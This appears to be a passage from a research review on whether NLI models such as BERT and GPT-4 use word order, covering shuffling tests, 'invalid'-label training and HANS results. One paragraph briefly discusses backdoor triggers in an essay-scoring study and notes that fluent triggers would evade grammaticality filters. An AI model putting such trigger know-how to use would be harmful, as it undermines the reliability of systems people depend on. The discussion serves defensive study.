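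The noun swaps of Pham and colleagues come close to this test, and the results tend to suggest that BERT-family models are indifferent to such swaps. But the swapped sentences lack the human labels, and many of the swaps probably didn't change the right answer. Researchers could fix both problems by choosing verbs for which it matters who does what to whom, such as "bite", "chase" or "encourage", and by balancing likely and unlikely events.

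Whitammer and colleagues' restored sentences, in which another system put shuffled words back in order, provide a second check. A model that ignored word order would score the same on shuffled and restored sentences, and so would a model that could restore the order itself. BERT scored 13.9 points higher on the restored sentences in MultiNLI, so neither description fits it well. BERT seems to need only the words to answer many examples. On many of the others, it uses word order when the order is given but can't reliably restore it.

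### Training models to reject scrambled text

When a change destroys the meaning, the best response is to decline to answer, but an ordinary NLI model has no label for that. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on both normal and destroyed examples, with "invalid" as a fourth label. It then recognised 97.1% of the destroyed MultiNLI examples, but its accuracy on normal ones fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. Rejecting inputs on which the ordinary model was unsure caught only 58% of the destroyed examples, because that model is very confident even on nonsense.

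Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, developed this idea for word order. For every normal training example, they added a scrambled one labelled "invalid". They scrambled some by moving single words and others by moving blocks of two or three words, which keeps more of the original order. A BERT model trained this way on MultiNLI flagged 94.5% to 99.5% of scrambled examples from the matched set, depending on the block size and which sentence was scrambled, and wrongly flagged 1.4% of normal ones. It also flagged at least 93.9% of scrambled examples from ANLI, which it wasn't trained on.

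High detection rates don't show that the model now uses word order to draw inferences. It could have learned to spot ungrammatical text first and then label everything else as before. HANS, a word-overlap test, is a better check because its sentences are grammatical. The table shows accuracy on pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it.

| Hypothesis | Ordinary BERT (%) | BERT trained to reject scrambled text (%) |
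| --- | --- | --- |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | 0.58 | 38.14 |
| a complete phrase or clause from the premise | 2.66 | 11.48 |

The training helped with sentences it never directly addressed, so the model seems to have learned something about structure as well as how to spot nonsense. The model still gave the wrong answer most of the time. Al-Negheimish and colleagues say the mechanism behind the improvement isn't clear.

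The method also failed in part on SWAG, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely ending to a short scene. Scrambling the opening sentence barely affected the trained model. A model can choose the right ending for 60% of these examples without the opening sentence, so training does little to make it use that sentence.

Rejecting ungrammatical sentences might also protect against some triggers, since "nobody a woman makes a purchase" is ungrammatical. A model that did this would be safe from that attack even if it gave "nobody" the same weight as before, but a fluent trigger would still work. In the essay study, Singla and colleagues used separate detectors for improbable wording and for triggers. The first used GPT-2 and caught every shuffled essay for one exam question. The second looked for words with unusually high attribution and identified essays containing triggers with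 an average accuracy of 94.3%.

### Scrambled text and large language models

As language models improve, it becomes more likely that accuracy survives because the model recovers the original text. Even GPT-2 could often recover word order. Whitammer and colleagues gave it the earlier context and the next seven words in no particular order. Of the 5,040 possible orders, it gave the true one the highest probability 83% of the time. Cao and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could restore sentences with the letters scrambled inside each word.

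A model that can restore scrambled text on request does not necessarily restore a scrambled hypothesis before labelling it. Unscrambling letters is also a different problem from reordering shuffled words, because the words stay in their places. Still, a model with this ability could keep its answers on scrambled text because it recovers the original sentence. High accuracy after shuffling is therefore weaker evidence that GPT-4 ignores word order than it was for BERT.

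GPT-4's success on the word-overlap test by Yuan and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but a model that ignored word positions could infer the answer from "was" and "by" in the test's passive premises. Pairing an active premise such as "The lawyer encouraged the actor" with "The actor encouraged the lawyer" would remove that clue.

Deleting words can affect current models quite differently. In the 2026 test by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave most MultiNLI pairs a single label after their nouns were deleted. If that label was "neutral", the model may have treated the damaged text as inconclusive, since "neutral" is the closest of the three labels to a refusal. An older classifier that kept its original answers would score higher on the same damaged pairs, but its behaviour would be harder to defend.

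Overall accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, as the pseudo-word test on GPT-5.4 showed. A scrambling test on a current model should therefore report how many answers stayed the same as well as overall accuracy. It should also include intact sentences with reversed roles and let the model reply that a sentence makes no sense.
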